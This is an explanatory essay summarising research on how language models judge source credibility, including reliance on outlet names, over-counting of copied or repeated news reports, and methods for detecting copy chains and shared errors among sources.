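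It is often unclear which sites are similar. One could compare a page with other takeover stories, other stories on the same site, other sites that use invented bylines, or other stories about companies of that size, and each comparison may give a different answer. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The average accuracy of the whole South Florida Standard would have been too low an estimate for its news articles and too high for its staff biographies. Reductionists who appeal to the general reliability of testimony face the same objection, since people are usually right about their own taste in music and less often about politics. A narrower class fits the claim better but contains fewer past cases. When reasonable choices of class give answers from 15% to 40%, a model should say that the claim is unconfirmed and probably false, not offer 24% as if someone had measured it.

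A language model's prior may also be out of date. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says the prince "reasoned justly", since nothing in his experience resembled water turning solid, but the prince was wrong. In a note, Hume adds that people in a hot country have never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they cannot be sure what happens to it there. Similarly, a model has not seen the months after its training cutoff, so it cannot be sure what happened in them.

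In the takeover example, the prior of 5% dates from when there was only talk of a deal. If the two companies have since begun formal negotiations, and 40% of such negotiations end in a deal, the same weak report would raise the probability to 80% instead of 24%. A model that cannot tell whether negotiations have begun should include that possibility in its prior. If it puts the chance at 20%, its prior becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%, and the report raises this to 45%. The model's estimate of that chance has to be realistic, because a higher prior raises its belief in the report equally whether the takeover is real or invented.

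## Do models weigh the source or the look of the page?

A report's likelihood ratio depends on who made the report, so a model can't assign a sensible confidence without telling good sources from bad ones. It can judge a web page by the name on it and by how the text reads, including its tone, its figures and its account of how the writer found something out. A language model can imitate these features of the text very easily. A name is harder to fake, although content farms can do it by buying lapsed domains.

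Source credibility is how much a source's track record, checking and motives justify believing it. Communication researchers have mostly studied how much people actually believe a source, which may differ. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found that Americans believed the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more than the Soviet newspaper Pravda about atomic submarines. B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng later distinguished presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. A reader who trusts a birth date because it comes from a civil registry is relying on presumed credibility.

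### Which kinds of source models favour

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models make similar assumptions. They used only fictional material so that the models couldn't answer from their training. They started with 373 invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters, to produce 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible tables. They also invented the sources, which were government offices, newspapers with typical American names, private individuals, and social media users such as @GrantedMortal7505. Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, then had to choose between the two versions.

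The source preference score is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

$$\text{SP} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables without sources})$$

Suppose a model gives version A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 65% when A comes from a registry and B from a social media user, the score is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Schuster and colleagues averaged the scores over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an answer because of its position.

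Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. Overall, the models ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The ranking is sensible for facts such as birth dates, for which a registry is likely to be more reliable than a stranger. But the sources were invented and have no record of accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the models gave them the right amount of weight.

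The models were much worse at leaving a question open. When the two tables are shown without sources, nothing in them favours either version, so a model should abstain. But when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources changed these figures little for most models.

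A model's answer about which sources it trusts is also an unreliable guide to its behaviour. When the researchers asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers mostly matched the choices the models had made between tables. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing between tables.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

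The models stopped following the ranking when a less credible source appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government office against a social media user and showed the user's table twice under the same name. Every model favoured the user's version, and the scores moved by 30 points on average. They moved by 34 points when two different users gave identical tables. But when the researchers named both users above a single table, the scores moved by only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version.

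The models responded strongly to repeated text and weakly to an additional witness, which is close to the reverse of what the evidence warrants. They may therefore give an article's claims too much weight when a search returns several copies of it, though copies on different sites raise further questions.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government offices and social media users, so the model could not succeed by memorising types of source.

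This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55 when a government table competed with a repeated table that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. When the repeated table came from a social media user, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These results come from one small model reading neat tables, whereas rewritten articles rarely match word for word. Still, they suggest that developers could train much of this weakness away.

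### Familiar names

Real outlets also have reputations, which models pick up in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, asking which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with one another. In a similar test with research papers, preferences depended on the subject. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers.

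To test how much outlets' names mattered with real articles, the researchers took 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that places left-wing, centrist and right-wing coverage side by side. Each model had to pick one of three articles. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference for left-wing and centrist articles.

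Favouring a well-known outlet is often reasonable, and a model can recommend an article without believing it. The danger is that the model sees only the outlet's name, which anyone can copy. The website that took over the name of the Ashland Daily Tidings, for example, had the newspaper's reputation but none of its reporters. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its ordinary name but only 53% of the time under its handle on X, so the model had not reliably connected the two. Khan and colleagues warn that impersonators could exploit such gaps.

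Models also favour some sources by name when they search the live web. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, several of them released that year, search for products, hotels and research papers and select suitable ones. They then compared pairs of results in which one met exactly one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it disfavoured, the models chose the worse result 68% of the time. They chose it 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. Hiding the sites' names and addresses weakened the preference.

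One finding from the hotel study may well also apply to news of minor events. When a search result left out information that the user had asked for, models seemed to rely on assumptions about the site instead. Supplying the missing information made them rely less on the site's name. Reports of minor events are often short, so a model may be judging them mainly by the site's name.

Models can use better evidence about a source when they have it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt stated how often a source had been right before. Models followed the source's claim more often when that rate was higher, as they should, though not necessarily by the right amount. Real web pages rarely come with an audited accuracy rate, and a rate stated on a page can be made up. In the same experiment, models were especially ready to accept a claim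 presented as the official output of a lookup tool. Search results also reach a model through a tool, so models might trust a weak page more because a tool returned it.

A model's existing beliefs also affect how it weighs a page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that outside evidence is more persuasive when the model already leans towards the answer, and that the same evidence can help on questions a model finds hard but hurt on ones it can already answer. Two models may therefore draw different conclusions from the same page even if they trust its source equally.

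### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

A model that can rank sources may still repeat claims from the worst one. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tests models' media literacy with documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters. GPT-4o wrote the documents in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to the anonymous forum 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiracy writing. Each document carried a matching web address or other source label, and the prompt told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

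In the first task, the model was asked a factual question, such as the size of an agency's budget, and had to abstain because the only relevant document was unreliable. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable one. In the third, it had to write a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document without including information found only in the unreliable one. The table shows failure rates when the unreliable document was in the style of 4chan and the reliable one, in the second and third tasks, was in the style of the New York Times.

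| Model | Only a bad source | Good and bad sources conflict | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 24.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 13.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 3.0% | 54.3% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always repeated the forum's figure when it had no other source (first column), even though it nearly always chose the newspaper when it had both (second column). A model reading a claim that appears only on weak pages is in the first situation, where preferring the better source doesn't help because there isn't one.

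The models could identify poor sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a piece of fan fiction was creative writing and should be used with caution, but its summary then named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the fan fiction. Models that reason at length before answering did better overall. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better still.

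Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real articles by the news agency Reuters with articles from unreliable sites on the same events, and added contradictory versions of a trivial detail to each pair, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt. Failures were more common than with the synthetic documents (28.8% compared with 20.3% for GPT-4o). The real articles in each pair were written in similar styles, so the models may have relied partly on style to spot the bad source in the synthetic set, a clue that convincing imitations of news writing would remove.

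When the only source is untrustworthy, the test counts any response except abstention as a failure. That is right for fan fiction, but an anonymous forum post about a real event is usually weak evidence, and a useful answer could report its figure as unconfirmed. The scores therefore show that models give too much weight to bad sources, but not whether they can express appropriate doubt.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* and found that most relied more on documents than on users' assertions. Most also struggled to tell helpful outside information from harmful information, though training on varied examples improved this considerably.

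### The look of evidence

Early research suggested that the way a page reads matters little to models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web passages on disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer. They gave models one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or made a passage less convincing. Adding a sentence that said the passage was about the question made models agree with it substantially more often.

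That experiment tested models that are now old, such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4, without showing them web addresses or dates, so the result does not measure how much models rely on named sources. Later work also shows that one aspect of presentation, whether a claim seems to come from careful analysis, matters a great deal.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, into simulated workplace chats where four sources disagreed about a number. In one chat, an investment team wanted to know what share of its customers a company kept. An analyst said 75%, while a senior partner, a bank and a customer gave figures averaging 46%. The researchers measured how far the model's estimate moved towards the analyst:

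$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the analyst's figure and $c$ is the average of the other three. A score of 0 means that the estimate equals that average, 1 means that it equals the analyst's figure, and 0.5 means that it is halfway between them.

A bare claim from the analyst had little influence. When the analyst described a plausible method with valid statistics, the score rose by 0.445 on average, which is reasonable because a good method is evidence. The researchers then kept the method but made the statistics impossible. The analyst now reported a 95% confidence interval (a range meant to reflect sampling error) of 74.97% to 75.03% from 2,400 accounts, although a sample that size would give roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. Across three subjects, adding the impossible statistics to the description of the method had about 74% as much influence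 as adding valid ones.

When asked to review the analyst's claim by itself, all six models identified the overly narrow interval in at least 95% of reviews. In the group chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in only 29% of cases, and in about half of those it endorsed the analyst anyway. One model called an interval "suspiciously tight" and then described the same analyst's work as the most methodologically rigorous. In a marketing example, no model identified the impossible figure in more than 23% of reviews, so there the models mostly lacked the ability to spot the error rather than failing to use it.

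Pradhan and Goley found a similar pattern inside two open-weight models. They could use the models' internal activity to tell valid statistics from impossible ones when a claim stood alone, but did hardly better than chance when it appeared among four sources. Some empty jargon had little influence on the models, such as a description of a method unsuited to the task. A sensible-looking method influenced them even when the numbers did not fit it.

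Warnings in the prompt did not reliably help models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. A general request to think critically had almost no effect. Asking the models to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of impossible figures, but it usually reduced the influence of valid ones by a similar amount. A checklist naming the exact faults to look for, which someone would have to know in advance, helped some models make the distinction, but it also reduced trust in sound evidence in several models. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's reliance on the analyst fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid.

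These findings conflict less with those of Wan and colleagues than they seem to. Adding references changes how a passage looks, whereas describing a sample and a method appears to add facts, and models seem to respond to those apparent facts without verifying them. For a claim about a minor event, an invented survey with a stated sample size could therefore be more persuasive than an honest one-line report.

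### Advertising and other interested speech

A company's announcement may deserve less trust because the company gains if people believe it. Pradhan and Goley's experiment offers some evidence on whether models make this adjustment. They added a remark meant to disclose a conflict of interest to half of the messages from the analyst, and did the same for the bank and the customer or their equivalents. In the marketing chat, for example, an advertising agency reported good results from a campaign, and a colleague mentioned that the agency had used those results to ask for twice its fee. These remarks changed reliance on the analyst by only 0.018 on average, about a twenty-fifth of the effect of presenting a method and statistics.

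That result is worrying, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The remarks were indirect, and some of them would give a reader more reason to trust the source. One supposed conflict was that an analyst's model had predicted an outbreak two weeks before the official system caught it. That is a good track record, and a language model would be right to give it more weight. The messages were also office estimates, not advertisements.

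A better test would attribute the same announcement to either the company or an unconnected reporter, and vary what the company stood to lose by lying. A model that treated all promotion alike would fail, even if it was suspicious of advertising in general.

### What assistants cite on the live web

Most of these experiments gave models documents that the researchers had chosen. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) instead questioned ChatGPT, Perplexity and Qwen Chat through their ordinary websites with search turned on. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters. They asked about each claim both as someone checking it and as someone who believed it. They then looked up the sites the assistants cited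 in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and lists of other known sources.

| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% |

The low rates of bad citations understate the risk because each answer cites many pages. About 15% of GPT-5's answers cited at least one disinformation site, as did 3.5% of Perplexity's. When Qwen Chat cited non-credible sources, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer. The assistants had particular trouble with the war in Ukraine, on which they together cited about 130 disinformation sources, around three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets.

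GPT-5 automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode in about 10% of conversations. Its credible share was 85.8% in those conversations and 69.8% in the rest, but some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that triggered the switch.

These results are probably better than an assistant would manage with an obscure recent event. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and about a quarter of the sites that ChatGPT cited were fact-checking sites. But perhaps nobody has checked a report that a small firm has appointed a new finance chief. The percentages also leave out unrated sites, which would include many of the little-known sites that report such events. An assistant can therefore score well because it found good sources or because nobody had rated the bad ones.

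### Does favouring established outlets penalise small ones?

If models learn to trust well-known institutions, they may reject true reports from small, local or non-English outlets. The experiments give this objection some support. The models Schuster and colleagues tested favoured newspapers with larger circulations, even though circulation is weak evidence that a particular birth date is correct. In tests by Vykopal and colleagues, credible sources supported 87% of Perplexity's factual statements about health but only 67% of those on local matters. Some of that gap may come from poor local sources, and some from good ones that have no credibility rating. The researchers also acknowledge that the ratings may have regional or cultural biases.

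Models can also be too skeptical of whole kinds of journalism. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, asked four models to classify genuine articles as real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 mislabeled entertainment stories as fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 by 8.8 points. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news made little consistent difference. In some explanations, the models treated claims about private life as unverifiable, or entertainment reporting as inherently weaker. Yet the gossip site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it.

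A source's weight should depend on how often it publishes false reports of this kind, not on its size or fame. On a council resignation, a local paper whose reporter was in the room may deserve more weight than a national one. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested slightly favoured newspapers from the same place as the subject, so a preference for institutions doesn't have to exclude local knowledge.

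Ignoring sources would be worse, since a model would then trust fan fiction as much as an encyclopaedia. Models can also be cautious without being unfair. In Lai's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap between entertainment and hard news. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news cut its false alarms on such stories by about half, with no detectable loss in its ability to catch fake ones, though the same prompt did little for GPT-5.2.

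The reply is less convincing for an outlet with no record to check. A new Spanish-language site covering one town may look much like a content farm to a model, and even a model that starts out neutral about the site will give its reports little weight. This is a real drawback, but it is smaller if the model calls a report unconfirmed instead of fake, since an outlet being unknown is a reason for less confidence in its report but doesn't suggest that the event didn't happen.

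## Do models count copies as separate confirmations?

When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same table twice, the models favoured the repeated information over information from a more credible source. Copies on the web are harder to recognise because they appear on different sites, often under different bylines. If a company sends a press release to a news agency and nine newspapers print the agency's story, a search can return ten or more pages that all rely on the company's claim. A model that counts them as ten separate confirmations will be far too confident.

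### How one source becomes ten pages

Newspapers buy stories (wire copy) from agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press, share articles with papers under the same owner, license articles from other outlets (syndication), and print press releases. These practices bring readers news that their own paper couldn't have gathered.

Reprinting was common long before language models. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) compared 2,207 domestic news items from two weeks of 2006 in five British national newspapers with agency copy, press releases and earlier coverage. About 30% of the items repeated agency copy almost word for word, and another 19% relied largely on it. Yet the papers credited an agency for only 1% of items and put a named journalist's byline on 72%. In total, 60% of items came wholly or mainly from agency copy, public relations material or both.

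A press release can pass through other outlets before it reaches a newspaper. Lewis and colleagues identified 259 stories that seemed to rest entirely on public relations material. Of these, 47% closely matched agency copy, so the agency had apparently reused a press release and the newspaper had then reused the agency's version. In another case, the chairman of the Friends of Norfolk Dialect sent a press release to 13 regional outlets. Local radio and news agencies picked it up, followed by the Times and the Guardian.

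A newspaper that checks a story before reprinting it adds some evidence. But 87% of the stories relied on a single primary source, and the papers visibly tried to verify it or add context in only half of those. They did so thoroughly in fewer than one in five. These figures could be too high or too low, because public relations work often leaves no trace, and a reporter may sometimes have gone to the same source as the agency and got the same quotations.

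### How a program finds copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured copying in 200,000 English articles published between 2017 and 2019, drawn at random from CC-News, a public archive of news pages. Checking every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons, so they used a standard shortcut for finding near-duplicates.

The program first cuts the opening 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words, called shingles. "The mayor resigned on Tuesday evening" contains two of them, "the mayor resigned on Tuesday" and "mayor resigned on Tuesday evening". The Jaccard similarity of two articles is the number of shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either:

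$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two articles have 200 shingles each and share 150, there are 250 different shingles in all, and the similarity is 0.6.

A method called MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity without comparing the full sets. A hash function turns every shingle into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each article. Two articles have the same smallest number when they share the shingle that produced it, and the probability of that equals their Jaccard similarity. Metales and colleagues repeated this with 64 different hash functions. If two articles match on 48 of the 64 numbers, their estimated similarity is 0.75. Locality-sensitive hashing then sorts the articles into groups so that similar ones usually land together, and the program compares only articles within a group. It links two articles from different outlets when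 their estimated similarity is about 0.6 or more, then joins the linked pairs into copy chains.

The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the 12,243 chains contained two outlets, but 165 contained between 11 and 50. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many articles' near-copies were missing.

Metales and colleagues then had an AI assistant label 150 of the linked pairs by kind of copying. Two of the authors labelled 70 of those pairs without seeing the assistant's answers, and mostly agreed with it. The assistant labelled 52 pairs as wire stories, 40 as articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, 22 as syndicated articles, 8 as press releases, and 1 as an article that another site had republished. The remaining 27 had been linked by mistake because they shared boilerplate, such as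 login pages. Deleting lines that recurred across many articles left only 3 mistaken links among 119 linked pairs, but also removed 7 genuine links.

The program can find only copies that keep most of the original wording. It detected 92% of test reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and last 30%. But when three language models each paraphrased 200 articles, it linked none of the rewrites to the originals. Changing one word can alter five shingles, so a thorough rewrite leaves almost no shingles in common with the original. The sampled articles predate ChatGPT, and the program would miss many of the machine-written copies that sites publish today.

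### What three reprints do to a model's verdict

To test whether models treat copies as confirmations, Metales and colleagues gave four models claims about invented people, such as where a "Ta Tasken" was born. Each model saw reports from invented outlets and had to answer "True" or "False". The researchers had labeled some claims true and others false, but the models had no way to tell which was which and accepted both kinds at nearly the same rates. The table shows how often the models accepted the 80 claims labeled false.

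| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

If the copying is automatic, three copies justify no more belief than one report, so the first two columns should match. For the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4, they differ widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted almost everything after one report, a different failure that removing copies cannot fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise of 12 points was small enough to be due to chance.

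Llama 3.2 seems to have responded to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from the same outlet, it accepted none of the claims. Counting outlets is a poor safeguard, since one person can set up many cheaply. Attributing the copies to Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News did not raise any model's acceptance rate, and phi4's fell to 55%. Metales and colleagues suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may have looked suspicious.

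A note saying that the reports came from a single source barely affected the two small models, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance too far. The note should have returned the model to its confidence after one report, when it accepted 64% of the false claims. Instead, it accepted no claims, true or false. The model also followed such notes when they might have been wrong. It accepted claims backed by three differently worded reports every time, but only 36% of the time when a note called the reports rewrites of one story. A mistaken warning about copying could therefore cause it to reject true claims. A false note that identical copies were independent did not raise its acceptance.

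Some of this effect comes from making models choose between "True" and "False", because a small change in confidence can flip the answer. Metales and colleagues repeated part of the test with "Unsure" as a third option. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose "Unsure" for 89% of the false claims after one report, and for all of them after three copies with the note, which is a reasonable response to a single unknown source. Without the note, three copies still cut its "Unsure" answers to 41%, and phi4's acceptance rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

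The experiment used only 80 claims per cell and one-sentence reports, and all four models date from 2025 or earlier. It shows that the error exists but not how common it is in current assistants.

### Newer models, told who copied whom

Stronger models can weigh dependent reports almost perfectly when they know how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models a yes-or-no question and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The cases covered four levels of dependence between reports from the same source, from independent errors to perfect copies. The prompt stated all the probabilities and which reports shared a source, so each of the 2,976 cases had one correct answer.

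Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Two cheaper models, both with reasoning turned off, did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three perfect copies about as much weight as 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna tended to stay near the starting probability regardless of the reports.

Telling a model to use only the earliest report from each source can make its answers worse. This instruction helped Haiku when the reports were perfect copies, cutting its average squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But when the reports were independent, it raised Haiku's error from 0.014 to 0.043, and Opus's and Sol's from almost zero to 0.044. Two reports can share a source without being copies, for example when a reporter calls the same official again after new documents appear. Shao and colleagues also tried a note explaining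 that copies add nothing but that separate reports from one source may add something. The note barely harmed any of the four models, but with perfect copies it helped Haiku much less than the stricter instruction did.

These results suggest that the best models have little trouble with the arithmetic. But a web search doesn't show who copied whom, so a model has to work that out from the pages. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, most models discount exact repetitions, which helps somewhat with verbatim reprints but not with rewrites. Recognising that pages are connected may not be enough either. Shao and colleagues cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) as showing that models can identify where evidence came from and still fail to use that information.

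### Showing the model one report per copy chain

Because a note had helped the small models so little, Metales and colleagues tried changing the models' input. Software grouped the incoming reports into copy chains and gave the model only the earliest report from each chain. They first tested this in a simulated news stream where each false claim had one original report and ten copies. With the shingle-based detector, the four models accepted between 10 and 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most 4.2 points fewer of the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it had usually accepted the false claim after the first report.

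Simple counting rules did worse. Accepting any claim with three reports let in every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains let in 57% of the copied falsehoods, because any copy the detector missed looked like a second source. If the detector catches each copy 92% of the time, the chance of missing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. An attacker can therefore beat this rule by sending more copies. The rule also blocked the half of the true claims that came from a single source, as many true reports of minor events do.

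Rewritten copies passed straight through the shingle-based detector, so Metales and colleagues added a test based on names and numbers. A rewrite changes the sentences but usually keeps the people, places, dates and sums, whereas a second reporter tends to find another witness or another figure. The test lists these items, along with quotations, in both articles and calculates the share of the later article's items that are new:

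$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}$$

$E(o)$ is the set of items in the earlier report and $E(r)$ is the set in the later one. If two of the later report's ten items are new, its novelty is 0.2. The test classifies any later report with novelty below 0.4 as a copy.

This entity-novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 81% of Llama 3.2's and 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the authors had labelled as independent reports of the same event. When phi4 added a few invented names, figures and quotations to its rewrites, the test caught 74% of them.

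The test did badly on ordinary journalism. It flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that shared a source, such as a press release, because journalists usually add details of their own. An article that adds an analyst's comment to a company's announcement of a deal contains something new, so the test would count it as a second source for the deal, even though the analyst may have no independent knowledge that the deal happened.

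The test also ignores what an article says about the names in it. "The minister confirmed the payment" and "the minister denied the payment" contain the same items. If a denial mentions nobody new, the software could classify it as a copy of the story it denies and hide it from the model.

The researchers then ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles, into which they had inserted the claims. The table shows what the two small models accepted when they saw every report and when they saw only one from each chain.

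| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, two coordinated sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

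The gains on rewrites are impressive, partly because the detector's misses clustered. It missed none in 17 of 20 sets of ten plain rewrites. The result for reprints overstates how well the method works, because Metales and colleagues had found those chains with the same shingle-based detector. Llama 3.2 also accepted true claims 10 points less often, because repetition had been leading it to accept those too. The models still read only a sentence and an outlet's name, not the whole article, and nobody has tested the method on claims that occur naturally in the news.

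Removing copies barely helped when two sources had agreed on a false claim but written about it separately. Their articles share little text and few details, just as two honest independent reports do, so a detector strict enough to merge them would also merge genuine confirmations. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text, at who owns the outlets, when they published and whether they share errors. He and Govindan, for example, linked 18 sites through a shared advertising account, a connection that a model could not have found from the articles alone.

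### What shared mistakes reveal

Two students who make the same odd mistakes on a test probably copied, whereas shared correct answers may mean that both studied. Database researchers used this idea in truth-discovery algorithms, which work out from conflicting claims alone which sources are accurate and which copy. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) illustrates the idea with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Wrong entries are in italics.

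| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | MIT | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | UC Irvine | Google |
| Source 2 | *Berkeley* | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | *AT&T* | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | *Wisconsin* | Microsoft Research | *BEA* | *Washington* |
| Source 4 | MIT | *Wisconsin* | Microsoft Research | *BEA* | *Washington* |
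| Source 5 | *Microsoft* | *Wisconsin* | Microsoft Research | *BEA* | *Washington* |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from Source 3, and Source 5 introduced a further error. A majority vote therefore gets three of the five employers wrong.

Shared errors are much stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time, each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries and answers the rest independently. Two independent sources both give the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768, which is only 1.2 times as high. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004, compared with about 0.16 if one copies, so copying makes a shared error about 400 times as likely. Copying also makes a disagreement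 only a fifth as likely.

Sources 1 and 2 share three right answers and disagree twice, which gives a likelihood ratio for copying of 1.2³ × 0.2², or about 0.07. Sources 3 and 4 share two right answers and three wrong ones, which gives a ratio of about 90 million.

The algorithm isn't given the correct answers, so it works in rounds. It estimates which sources copy, gives their shared entries less weight in the vote, and uses the winning answers to estimate copying again. In the example, it first puts the probability of copying between Sources 1 and 2 at 0.87, because they agree on three of the five entries. Once those three entries look correct, the probability falls to 0.18, while it stays high among the other three sources. This version gets four of the five employers right. Another version, which also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight, gets all five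 right by the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates range from 0.97 for Source 1 to 0.21 for Source 5, close to the true values of 1 and 0.2.

*Data Fusion* (2015), by the same researchers, describes a test on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for computer science books. The researchers checked 100 of the books against their covers. A majority vote was right for 71, and the algorithm that considered both accuracy and copying was right for 87. When only the ten most-copied stores voted, the result was right for 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

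This approach could expose some coordinated sites, since sites that repeatedly publish the same false stories will share errors even if they never copy a sentence. But it needs many overlapping claims that someone can eventually check. A new site with one story about a council resignation offers almost nothing to compare. The method also works best when sources disagree openly, and sites rarely publish competing accounts of an invented event.

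Shared errors are also weaker evidence of copying when the text is machine-written. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall or come from the same developer. If two sites use similar models to fill in a missing detail, the models might therefore invent the same one, even though neither site copied the other. A model reading those sites may share the tendency, which would make it more likely to accept the invented detail.

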